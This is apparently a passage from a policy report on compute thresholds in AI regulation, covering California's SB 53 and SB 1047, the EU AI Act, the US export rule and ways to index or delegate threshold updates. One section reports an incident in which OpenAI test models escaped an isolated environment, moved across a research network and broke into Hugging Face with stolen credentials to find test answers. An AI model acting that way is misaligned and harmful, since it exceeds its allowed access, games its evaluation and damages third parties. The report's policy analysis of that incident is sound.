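Leaving SB 53's threshold fixed immediately affects the duties attached to each model. A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations therefore needs no report, even if it was the best in the world at something when released. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Based on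 Anthropic's figures, the law may be generating no evidence about several of the models that would be most informative.

Nesov's calculation is more reassuring. Suppose the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods that became available later in 2026 need about a third as much compute for the same result. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10^26 operations, which is the states' threshold, so few developers could do it. Both inputs are guesses. Even if they are right, the threshold would have no margin, and after the next improvement in methods a developer could match Fable 5 while staying below it.

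### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, outside the scope of regulation. The incident was serious, but it is weaker evidence against the threshold than McCandlish implied.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's report, which draws on OpenAI's account, the models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to gain wider access, then moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems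 using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, then-unreleased model. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the local news site Mission Local.

OpenAI had no duty to report any of this to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to KQED, this was because the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The official was apparently not referring to the compute threshold.

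SB 53 requires a report only if the model is in the tier and the event fits the definition of a critical safety incident. Because OpenAI keeps its training totals private, outsiders can't tell whether these models were in the tier. But the event didn't fit the definition, so it would have gone unreported even if California's threshold had been 10^25. A wider definition of an incident would fix this. California's review of its AI laws in November 2026 recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

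If the legislature amends SB 53's definition to cover escapes during testing but leaves the threshold at 10^26 operations, a model trained with less compute could do exactly what OpenAI's model did in this incident, and its developer would still not have to report it.

The attack did more than any evidence about compute to reopen political debate over SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted a stronger version.

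### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25, a tenth of the current threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, where the lower threshold would add duties that the states don't impose today.

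David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, has led the opposition. In October, he wrote that some ideas in a federal bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 would cover developers whose models use a hundredth as much compute. He also argued that safety rules carry fixed costs, which rich companies can absorb more easily than small ones, so the bill could end up protecting the incumbents (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

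McCandlish's disclosure, four days later, weakened the first part of this argument. If some of the models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, then 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. The hundredfold gap may hold for the very largest runs, but there is no public record of a run at 10^27, and the largest that Epoch AI lists is about half that size.

The worry about startups is justified as far as compute goes. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and would cost about $3 million now, which a startup with modest funding can afford. So a threshold of 10^25 can't protect small companies by itself, and it will protect them less each year.

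Anthropic's proposal would protect startups through a size test, since it applies to large developers. If "large" means yearly revenue above $500 million, as in the state laws, the proposal would cover hardly any startups. Sacks's word "eventually" is still fair, because successful startups grow and inflation erodes a fixed dollar threshold. But a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford to write a safety framework. The EU's tier already includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations and offered there, regardless of the developer's revenue, so the American rule would add less work for many companies than it seems.

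The strength of the fixed-cost argument depends on the duties. A transparency report mostly collects test results and descriptions that a careful developer already has. A yearly independent audit costs much more, so the case for exempting smaller companies is stronger. Anthropic's statement that it would bear more of the burden than its rivals doesn't rebut Sacks's argument on this point. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it could easily pay for compliance on several more models.

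Both sides have said less about how long the new number would last. If a model advanced the frontier in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations, other developers could match it with less than 10^25 after two years at g = 3, or after about 11 months at g = 10. If the model took 3 × 10^25, those periods would shrink to one year and under six months. For a danger-based tier with light duties, 10^25 is clearly a better number than 10^26 today, but if it were also fixed permanently, it would have the same problem before the end of the decade.

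### Whether a crude filter is worth keeping

Some critics reject compute thresholds at any level. Sara Hooker, who doubts the link between compute and risk, argued in a 2024 essay that thresholds rely on predicting which capabilities appear at which scale, and that nobody can do this. She expected the thresholds then in force to fail to reduce risk.

Ball made an economic case the same year. Bank regulators can set duties by a bank's size because banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so AI developers try to cut it whether or not a law exists, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Small companies, academics and Chinese developers under export controls have to economise, while for the largest companies a tiny gain in efficiency saves millions of dollars. Ball's example was an openly available model from Cohere that beat the original GPT-4 about a year later with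 roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

Ball concluded that both ways of managing a threshold fail. If lawmakers raise it to follow the frontier, it covers only a few big companies that already test their models, and smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without being covered. If they leave it at 10^26, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under supervision, at a high cost and with no serious harms so far to justify it. Ball preferred technical standards and existing law, though he accepted that reporting requirements could remain for frontier models.

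Events have supported Ball's point about efficiency. Anthropic's models fell below 10^26 because better methods made large runs less necessary, and developers gain far more from saving compute than from avoiding a transparency report. Two of Ball's other premises look weaker now. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company. And according to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, which is a reason not to rely on the largest companies' voluntary care. Ball also left out a third option, lowering the number, which Anthropic now proposes.

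The best-known reply is that an imperfect filter is better than none. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, points out that a regulator can't learn whether a model is dangerous without testing it, and has to choose which models to test. Testing all of them would ruin many startups and waste effort on thousands of harmless systems. Other filters, such as a model's number of users, track capability less well, and many can be measured only after release. Transformer therefore favours the same two-stage approach as Heim and Koessler, using compute to select models and then testing them.

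That reply is convincing about cost, but it assumes that new dangers will first appear in the models with the most training compute. This was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute and was a fairly reliable guide to capability. Distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have since weakened that link.

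If a harmless model is above the compute threshold, later tests will show that it is harmless, and the developer will have lost some time and money. But the regulator never asks for tests of a dangerous model below the threshold, so the filter's failure to catch it goes undetected. Describing the threshold as a first filter is therefore a good defence of a low threshold with light duties, but a much weaker defence of a high one that some of the most capable models can avoid.

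Transformer suggests a partial repair, which it calls "a fudge" and which some versions of SB 1047 contained. The law can cover models above the threshold and also any model with similar capabilities. Most developers can still check quickly against a fixed number, and an efficient model can't escape the law just by using less compute. But developers just below the threshold lose some certainty, because they have to compare their models with others and courts have to decide what counts as similar.

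### Review and expiry clauses

A legislature that wants to keep a fixed number can at least commit itself to revisiting that number. A review clause requires someone to reconsider the number by a certain date, but the number stays in force if no one acts. An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, ends the number or the whole tier on a certain date unless the legislature renews it.

California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which begins by January 2027, is of the first kind. SB 1047 would have combined a review with a deadline. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have had to set new compute thresholds by 1 January 2027. If it missed that date, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted. The bill would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year, although prices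 change far more slowly than training methods.

Who gains from delay depends on what happens to the threshold if the deadline for updating it passes. If the old number stays in force, as in SB 1047, delay helps developers whose models have fallen below it. If the whole tier expires, delay helps everyone who opposes the rules, because they only have to block a renewal. Expiry is risky for a legislature that worries about under-inclusion, since a deadlock would leave no models covered.

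The statute could avoid both problems by setting the threshold at 10^25 until 1 January 2029 and at 10^24 afterwards, unless the legislature chooses another number. Developers would know both figures from the start, and courts could apply either one. Companies that thought 10^24 was too low would have a reason to bring evidence to the legislature before 2029. However, the drafters would have to pick the second number years ahead, using a very uncertain estimate of how quickly algorithms will become more efficient.

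The timing of a review matters as much as the default, because the legislature has to pass a new law before the old threshold fails. SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's act will take effect more than a year after signing. Both legislatures had already spent months on the bills. With a tenfold margin and g = 3, a review that starts after one year leaves about another year to act. At g = 10, the review would have to start almost as soon as the law passed.

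Reviewers also need data on models below the threshold. California would have had no official way to learn what McCandlish chose to publish, because SB 53's reporting duties begin above 10^26 operations and the models in question were below that. A review clause works much better if large developers must also report privately the training compute of any model within a factor of ten below the threshold. This would add little work, since these companies already have to count their operations to know whether the law applies.

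Without such a clause, whether lawmakers reconsider the threshold depends on outside events. Hashim and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face attack and the November review, California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the review's recommendations from January 2027. The legislature can change the 10^26 threshold then, more than three years after the number first appeared in a federal order.

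## Writing an automatic adjustment into the statute

A legislature that doesn't want to vote on a new threshold every year or two can write a starting number and a formula for changing it into the statute. The threshold then changes on set dates without a new act. Heim and Koessler contrast this with the EU's AI Act and the 2023 executive order, which each set a number and asked officials to update it. None of the four laws with compute thresholds uses a formula.

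American merger law shows that an index can work for decades. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the federal antitrust agencies before completing a merger above a certain size. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at $50 million and tied it to gross national product (GNP), a measure of the country's total output. Each year the Federal Trade Commission adjusts the threshold by the percentage change in GNP and publishes the new figure, which takes effect 30 days later. By 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million.

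This works because the Commerce Department compiles the output figures for many other purposes and publishes them on a regular schedule, and no merging company is big enough to shift them noticeably. The threshold also moves slowly, by less than 5% a year on average. A compute threshold may have to move by a factor of three or more each year, so delays that hardly matter in merger law can make it ineffective.

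### What the drafters have to settle

The drafters first choose a series of figures for the threshold to follow and name the body that publishes it. They should also say what happens if that body stops publishing or changes its method. Then they decide how often the threshold moves, how far it may move at once and how much notice developers get.

How often an agency updates the threshold and how much notice it gives determine how old the underlying data can become. If the threshold ought to fall by a factor of g each year and the data are L years old, the threshold is too high by a factor of g^L. Suppose the agency updates it once a year and gives six months' notice. Just before the next figure takes effect, the data are 18 months old, and the threshold is too high by a factor of 5.2 if g = 3 and 32 if g = 10. Quarterly updates with three months' notice would reduce those maximum errors to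 factors of 1.7 and 3.2. In merger law, an 18-month lag produces a threshold error of about 7%.

Developers need notice mainly when the threshold falls, because a fall puts new duties on them. A rise can take effect at once.

The statute also has to specify which threshold applies to which model. California's vetoed SB 1047 priced a developer's computing power at the start of training, according to the text in ETO AGORA, and a law could fix the compute threshold on the same date. Developers would then know their duties before committing to a run. This rule is also more accurate than applying each new threshold to older models when the threshold falls with algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the threshold drops from 10^26 to 10^25 operations over two years. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations at the start of that period would exceed the new threshold, but it would be weaker than a new model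 trained with the same number of operations because its developer used older methods. The newer threshold should apply to the older model only if the developer improves it with newer methods.

Four kinds of index have appeared in proposals or legal texts, and only one of them lowers the threshold:

| Index | Aim it fits | Direction of the threshold | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | A fixed level of danger | Down | Whoever chooses the method of measurement |
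| Fraction of the largest training run | The frontier | Up, in jumps | The few developers with the largest runs |
| Strongest open-weight model | Controlling only what nobody can download | Up | Any developer that publishes a large model |
| Dollar floor with general inflation | Sparing small developers | Up, when converted into operations | Chip makers, cloud companies and the developer's own accountants |

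### Following algorithmic efficiency

The simplest efficiency index is an assumed rate written into the law. The threshold after t years is:

T(t) = T0 / a^t

A statute can divide its starting threshold, T0, by a each year, where a is the assumed yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the true factor is g, the threshold will be off by a factor of (g/a)^t after t years. With an assumed threefold fall and a true tenfold fall, the error after three years is a factor of (10/3)^3 ≈ 37. A threshold that began correctly at 10^26 would stand at 3.7 × 10^24 when it should be 10^23.

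That is a big error, but a fixed threshold would produce a much larger one. This table shows the error after three years for a threshold that was correct at the start.

| True yearly fall | Fixed number | Formula with a = 3 | Formula with a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 times too high | 3.4 times too low | 125 times too low |
| 3× | 27 times too high | correct | 37 times too low |
| 10× | 1,000 times too high | 37 times too high | correct |
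| 20× | 8,000 times too high | about 300 times too high | 8 times too high |
| 60× | 216,000 times too high | 8,000 times too high | 216 times too high |

If errors in both directions count equally, a formula does better than a fixed number whenever the assumed rate is below the square of the true rate. A formula that assumes a threefold rate does better if the true rate is above about 1.7, and nearly all published estimates are. One that assumes a tenfold rate does better only if the true rate is above about 3.2. A legislature that can't settle on a rate therefore still has good reason to write a slow one into the statute.

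Even a formula that lowers the threshold too slowly also makes a safety margin last longer. If the threshold starts at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous capability first needed, and the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a fixed threshold fails after 12 months, while one that falls threefold a year fails after about 23 months.

Legislators could try to make the adjustment more accurate by requiring a new estimate of the rate each year instead of assuming one. However, estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold, and the choice of statistic can affect the threshold more than a year of real progress does. In MIRI's analysis, switching from the median to the weighted average would change the following year's threshold nearly fourfold.

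Another flaw in the available data is that some of Epoch AI's training compute figures are estimates from benchmark scores. An efficiency index is supposed to show how the relationship between compute and scores changes over time, so it can't use compute figures calculated by assuming that relationship. Excluding those figures would leave a much smaller set of models, with few of the newest.

Another version adjusts each developer's compute count instead of the threshold. A regulator publishes a baseline training method, and developers with more efficient methods scale up their totals. If a company's methods need a quarter of the baseline's compute to reach the same capability, it multiplies its total by four. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations then counts as 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds a threshold of 10^26, so the company has to report it.

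A company-specific adjustment could cover a company with secret methods far ahead of everyone else's, which an industry-wide rate would miss. But the company would have to estimate its own advantage, and it would have an incentive to estimate low. Regulators would have to check the estimate with tests at several levels of capability, so they might as well use the test results directly.

The baseline also has to stay fixed unless the threshold changes with it. Regulators will be tempted to replace the baseline once better methods become standard, so that developers aren't comparing themselves with techniques nobody uses any more. If the threshold stays at 10^26 when they do, every developer's multiplier goes back to about one and the earlier progress is no longer counted. A new baseline that is five times as efficient should therefore come with a threshold a fifth as high. Statisticians avoid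 the same problem when they update a price index by linking the new basket of goods to the old one.

### Following the largest training run

Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the model with the most training compute, or set at a tenth of that amount. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes how a regulator could run it. At the start of each quarter, the regulator records the largest training run so far. For the next three months, the rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Developers know the threshold for the whole quarter, and under the paper's median forecast the tier stays at around 15 new models a year.

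An automatic adjustment that raises the compute threshold over time suits a tier meant for frontier models. A tier based on danger needs a threshold that falls, because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capabilities with less compute. Capping the increase or lengthening the notice period won't fix this.

Even for frontier models, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest known training run would move unevenly. In Epoch AI's list of training clusters, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 operations in December 2023, and no larger run appears until Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, in February 2025. The threshold would have stayed at 5 × 10^24 for 14 months and then risen sevenfold. Grok 4 would have raised it to 5 × 10^25 in July 2025, and it would still be there because Grok 4 remains the largest publicly known run.

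The size of the record is uncertain too. Another Epoch AI estimate puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Setting the threshold at one tenth of the record would put it at 3.5 × 10^25 or 4.6 × 10^25, depending on the estimate, so a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be in the tier only under the lower one. Its developer couldn't tell from its own training records whether the model was in the tier, though being able to do so is supposed to be a main advantage of counting compute.

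A threshold that depends on one company's run is also open to manipulation. Training an enormous model just to raise the threshold would cost far more than filing a transparency report, but a company could exaggerate its compute for free. If the index relied on public statements, a company could falsely announce a run of 10^27 operations, and every model below 10^26 would leave the tier. The index should therefore use only totals that developers have reported to the regulator under penalty for false statements. Averaging the largest runs of several developers would further reduce any one company's influence.

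Secrecy does less harm when the threshold is tied to the largest training run than when it is tied to an efficiency index. If a developer hides its largest run, the threshold stays too low and the tier covers more models than intended. A threshold tied to an efficiency index falls too slowly when developers hide their efficiency gains, so the tier leaves out dangerous models.

### Following the strongest open-weight model

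The United States put a moving compute threshold into federal regulations in January 2025. The AI Diffusion rule came from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, and required a licence to send the parameters of certain advanced models abroad. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, it covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and also any closed model that took fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight one. In effect, the threshold was:

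T = the larger of 10^26 and C_open

where C_open is the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model. The rule had a similar test for a closed model built from an open one. It stayed exempt unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of C_open, whichever was higher.

Both limits start to rise when C_open passes 10^26, because 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26. When the rule came out, C_open was too small to raise either one. Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a company released the weights of a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the main threshold would rise fivefold that day, to 5 × 10^26, and the limit on additional training would rise to 1.25 × 10^26.

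A threshold that rises as older capabilities become public suits export control well, because a licence requirement achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better model for free. BIS wrote that the risks might be most acute at the "constantly advancing frontier", and it wanted time to understand each generation of models before their parameters spread around the world. A rising threshold roughly serves that aim by keeping the licence requirement on models near the frontier.

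The same index could do damage in a safety law. Suppose an open-weight model turns out to give real help with a biological weapon. Closed models trained with less compute than the open one would leave the tier just as the danger became widespread, even if some of them gave the same help. Their developers would no longer have to report incidents or describe their safety tests, though that information would be no less useful than before. The threshold would also never come back down, because a published model can't be recalled.

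The exemption also needs tighter wording than the usual summaries give it. Thompson Hine (2025) describes it as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the most advanced open one, whereas ArentFox Schiff describes a comparison of operations. As algorithms improve, these two tests can give different results. If an open model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a stronger closed model with only 2 × 10^26, the closed model would be exempt under the operations test but not under the power test.

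Companies could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS to decide. Without these options, an exporter might have had to guess how much compute a competitor, possibly a foreign one, had used.

The moving threshold was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. The threshold remains on the books, unenforced, although many accounts treat the rule as gone. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the announcement began a rescission but was not a final action, and eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still refers to the control on model parameters. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO did treat the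 decision not to enforce as a rule that Congress can review.

### Following prices

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. From 2026 the dollar figure would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, which follows what households pay for things like rent and food.

Computation has been getting cheaper, with the number of operations a dollar buys doubling about every 2.1 years. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024, $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26. After three years of that trend, it would buy about 3.8 × 10^26. With 3% yearly inflation, the cost floor would also have risen to $109 million, enough for 4.2 × 10^26. The effective threshold would have tripled while the 10^26 in the statute stayed the same. Most of the rise comes from cheaper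 chips, and the inflation adjustment adds slightly to it.

The drafters would have needed an index of compute prices to keep the floor at the same number of operations, and that index would have lowered the floor to about $37 million. To keep the floor at the same capability, they would also have had to account for better algorithms. At g = 3, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1.4 million to match three years later.

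*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains how this affects efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy people. As a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people find it worth acquiring, and demand rises further above the level of access a government will tolerate. A rising dollar floor exempts these cheaper copies.

SB 1047 was wrong to adjust the cost of training for general inflation, but that adjustment suits other figures in a law like this. The bill also applied it to the $500 million of damage in its definition of critical harm, which makes sense because the aim is to keep the real amount of damage the same. It would also suit the $500 million revenue test in the current state laws, which measures whether a company can afford compliance.

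SB 1047 also had no official source for compute prices. Developers would have used average market prices for cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company near the floor could have chosen favourable price assumptions, and the state would have had to show that those assumptions were unreasonable.

### Whether AI has a series to follow

AI does not yet have a measure like national output, which an official body publishes regularly and regulated companies can't noticeably shift. The closest measure of capability is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a private institute runs it and can revise its method at any time. Researchers should be free to improve their methods, but if a statute used the index, a revision could immediately change companies' legal duties.

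A government could fairly easily create an official series for the largest training runs. Large developers would have to report their compute totals in confidence, including totals for models somewhat below the threshold. An agency could then publish a rounded average of the top few without naming anyone. The series would be official and regular, but a handful of regulated companies would still determine it. That is tolerable for a frontier-based tier, because the tier is meant to follow what those companies do, and they can't easily move the average except by training larger models or lying about their totals.

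An official efficiency series would be harder. Each year, a public laboratory could train models to a fixed score with the best methods it could find and publish the number of operations required. The small-scale experiments described earlier were similar and found slow rates of improvement, partly because they left out secret methods, distillation and gains that appear only in large runs. A public laboratory would miss the same gains. Its figure would be useful as a minimum rate, but a legislature that treated it as the full rate would leave the threshold too high.

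For a danger-based tier, a timetable with an assumed rate is a better choice for now than a series, because it needs no publisher. If the threshold starts at 10^25 in 2027 and falls threefold a year, it is 3.3 × 10^24 in 2028, 1.1 × 10^24 in 2029 and 3.7 × 10^23 in 2030. The statute can print these figures for a court to read.

### Objections and repairs

A timetable printed in the statute gives developers more certainty about their future duties than a fixed number that the legislature might replace at any time. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations for 2028 would know in 2027 that the rules will cover it. The usual complaint about indexing, that developers won't know their future duties, is fair for a measured index and for one that follows competitors' training runs.

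Limiting each adjustment helps with the less predictable indices. If a frontier-based threshold could at most double each quarter, the sevenfold jump after Grok 3 would have been spread over three quarters. The threshold could still rise sixteenfold in a year, much faster than the largest runs usually grow, so the limit would smooth jumps without making the threshold fall behind the trend.

The same kind of cap can do harm in an efficiency index. If a law lets the threshold fall by no more than threefold a year but algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, the threshold will be about 37 times too high after three years, just as if the drafters had assumed a threefold rate from the start. A cap should therefore come with a rule for what happens when the measured rate keeps exceeding it. For example, the law could require the agency to hold a public review of the cap if this happens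 two years in a row.

The risk of gaming is a stronger reason to avoid measured indices than to avoid indexing altogether. Developers can game a measured index by understating their efficiency, exaggerating their record of having no rivals, or publishing a large open model that exempts their own closed models from the rules. They can influence a timetable only by publicly lobbying the legislature to change it.

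The most serious objection is that a formula keeps lowering the threshold after its assumptions fail. If algorithmic progress slowed, or if methods that work on large training runs didn't work on small ones, the threshold would still fall until it covered student projects. A floor or an end date would prevent this. The timetable above could stop the reductions in 2030 and leave the last figure in force until the legislature acts, so a deadlock wouldn't end the tier.

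A formula also accounts for only one cause of change, algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should be able to adjust even a moving threshold, because people will learn more about which models are risky and because technology and society will change in other ways. Better defences against cyberattacks could justify lowering the threshold more slowly than the formula would. A sudden advance like reasoning training, which no timetable written beforehand would include, would justify lowering it faster.

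The main argument for a slow assumed rate with an override is that the threshold still changes on schedule by the amount that nearly all the evidence supports, even if the regulator is short of staff or under pressure to do nothing. The regulator then has to act only when the evidence shows that the threshold should differ from the scheduled one. The override should work in both directions, and the regulator should have to publish the evidence for each use. Without that duty, a company that lost the argument in the legislature could privately lobby the regulator for the same result.

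## Giving a regulator the power to change the number

A legislature can also set only a starting number and let an agency change it, which is called delegated updating. The agency can respond to unforeseen developments, such as the arrival of reasoning models, without waiting for a legislative session. The EU's AI Act works this way, as did a 2023 US executive order until President Trump revoked it. California legislators have twice put a similar power into a bill, but it has not become law.

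A law can give a regulator the power to change the number without requiring it to do so. It can also impose a duty to change the number, usually by a certain date or when some condition holds. A duty to advise requires only a recommendation, and the number stays the same until the legislature votes to change it. The AI Act and California's SB 53 can both appear to keep their thresholds up to date, but SB 53 contains only a duty to advise.

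### How the EU procedure works

The developer itself counts the operations used to train a model. Once the count exceeds 10^25, or the developer learns that it will, the developer must notify the Commission, and the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The tier's duties then apply unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer contesting the classification has to show from the model's capabilities that it doesn't present a systemic risk. This is hard to do early, because shortly before training begins, a developer usually knows that the run will cross the threshold but has no model to test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, suggest that the developer could instead compare the planned model's design or function with those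 of existing models.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria it applies are listed in an annex to the Act and include benchmark results and the model's reach. Each designation covers one model, and the Commission has to justify it.

The EU's number therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. The developer must show that a model above 10^25 operations doesn't belong in the tier, and the Commission must show that a model below that number does. If the Commission raised the number to 10^26, it could still include a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but it would have to find that model and justify the decision.

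Under Article 51(3), as it appears in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements. A delegated act lets the Commission amend or add to non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can also use one to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could bring test scores into the classification without changing the 10^25 threshold.

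Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In the version enacted in 2024, each of them has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one blocks the act, but neither can substitute a different number. If neither objects, the Commission's number takes effect.

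The word "shall" makes Article 51(3) a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary and the article sets no date, so in practice it is close to a discretionary power. The Commission also can't use it to change what the tier is for, because the definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, is in an article that Article 51(3) doesn't cover. If the Commission decided that the tier should follow a fixed level of danger, it would have to ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

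### Whether the Commission has used its power

The Commission does not appear to have used the power by December 2026. The official text as of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there has been no public sign of a change since.

An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. On 16 November, the EU's AI Office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter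 #115*. An amendment would need this kind of evidence, but an overview is only an early step towards proposing a new number.

Part of the difficulty may be that the Commission has received advice to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, published the study by Erben and colleagues in a collection, as the opinion of outside experts and not the official position of the JRC or the Commission.

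Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The enforcement authority would review the number twice a year, considering how many models the tier covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

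They considered three ways to manage the threshold: tying it to the largest training runs, reviewing it on fixed dates, and having a permanent expert body assess it continuously. They lean towards the permanent body because its staff would build up technical knowledge that an occasional committee wouldn't. However, developers would have less certainty and could face an unexpected assessment after a change. Emergency procedures could handle sudden breakthroughs, and a minimum period between changes would limit the disruption.

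In the same study, Erben and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a last resort. A lower number could bring many old models under the law, and they would rather use other rules once a capability has spread. That concern is reasonable, but a legislature can address most of it by applying each new number only to models whose training starts after the change. They mention a similar date requirement but object that it would complicate the law considerably. Developers would have to record one more fact, which seems a small burden if it allows the number to be lowered at all.

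Their case for 10^26 also depends on two observations that have since weakened. They believed training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, and they saw no sign that developers could get large gains from post-training existing models with little compute. They warned that a change in either could undermine their framework. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, as in Ho's central estimate, efficiency is now improving faster than the largest training runs are growing. Anthropic has also said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

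If the Commission had followed the advice, it would have had to designate many of those Claude models individually. Some might still have crossed 10^26 under the EU's broader counting rules, which include private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that such advice ages quickly, writing that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

Staffing is the better argument for raising the number. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models above 10^25 operations and 24 above 10^26. At that size, the unit would have about one person for every two models at the current threshold and three for every two at the higher one.

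But the other 53 models would still exist, and the regulator would have to designate any dangerous ones among them, which probably takes more work than reading a developer's notification. The true workload is also unknown. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25, for dates from August 2025 to August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007.

### The American record

The 2023 executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 figure was meant to apply until the Secretary replaced it. Heim and Koessler cite the order as an example of a threshold that officials could adjust. The Commerce Department hadn't replaced the figure when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost 15 months after President Biden signed it. The states then copied the interim number into their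 statutes without the instruction to update it.

California's SB 1047 would have created a stronger duty. Under the text in ETO AGORA, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, updating the separate thresholds for training and fine-tuning a model. The updated definition of which models the bill covered would have had to apply to those that pose a significant risk of causing critical harm.

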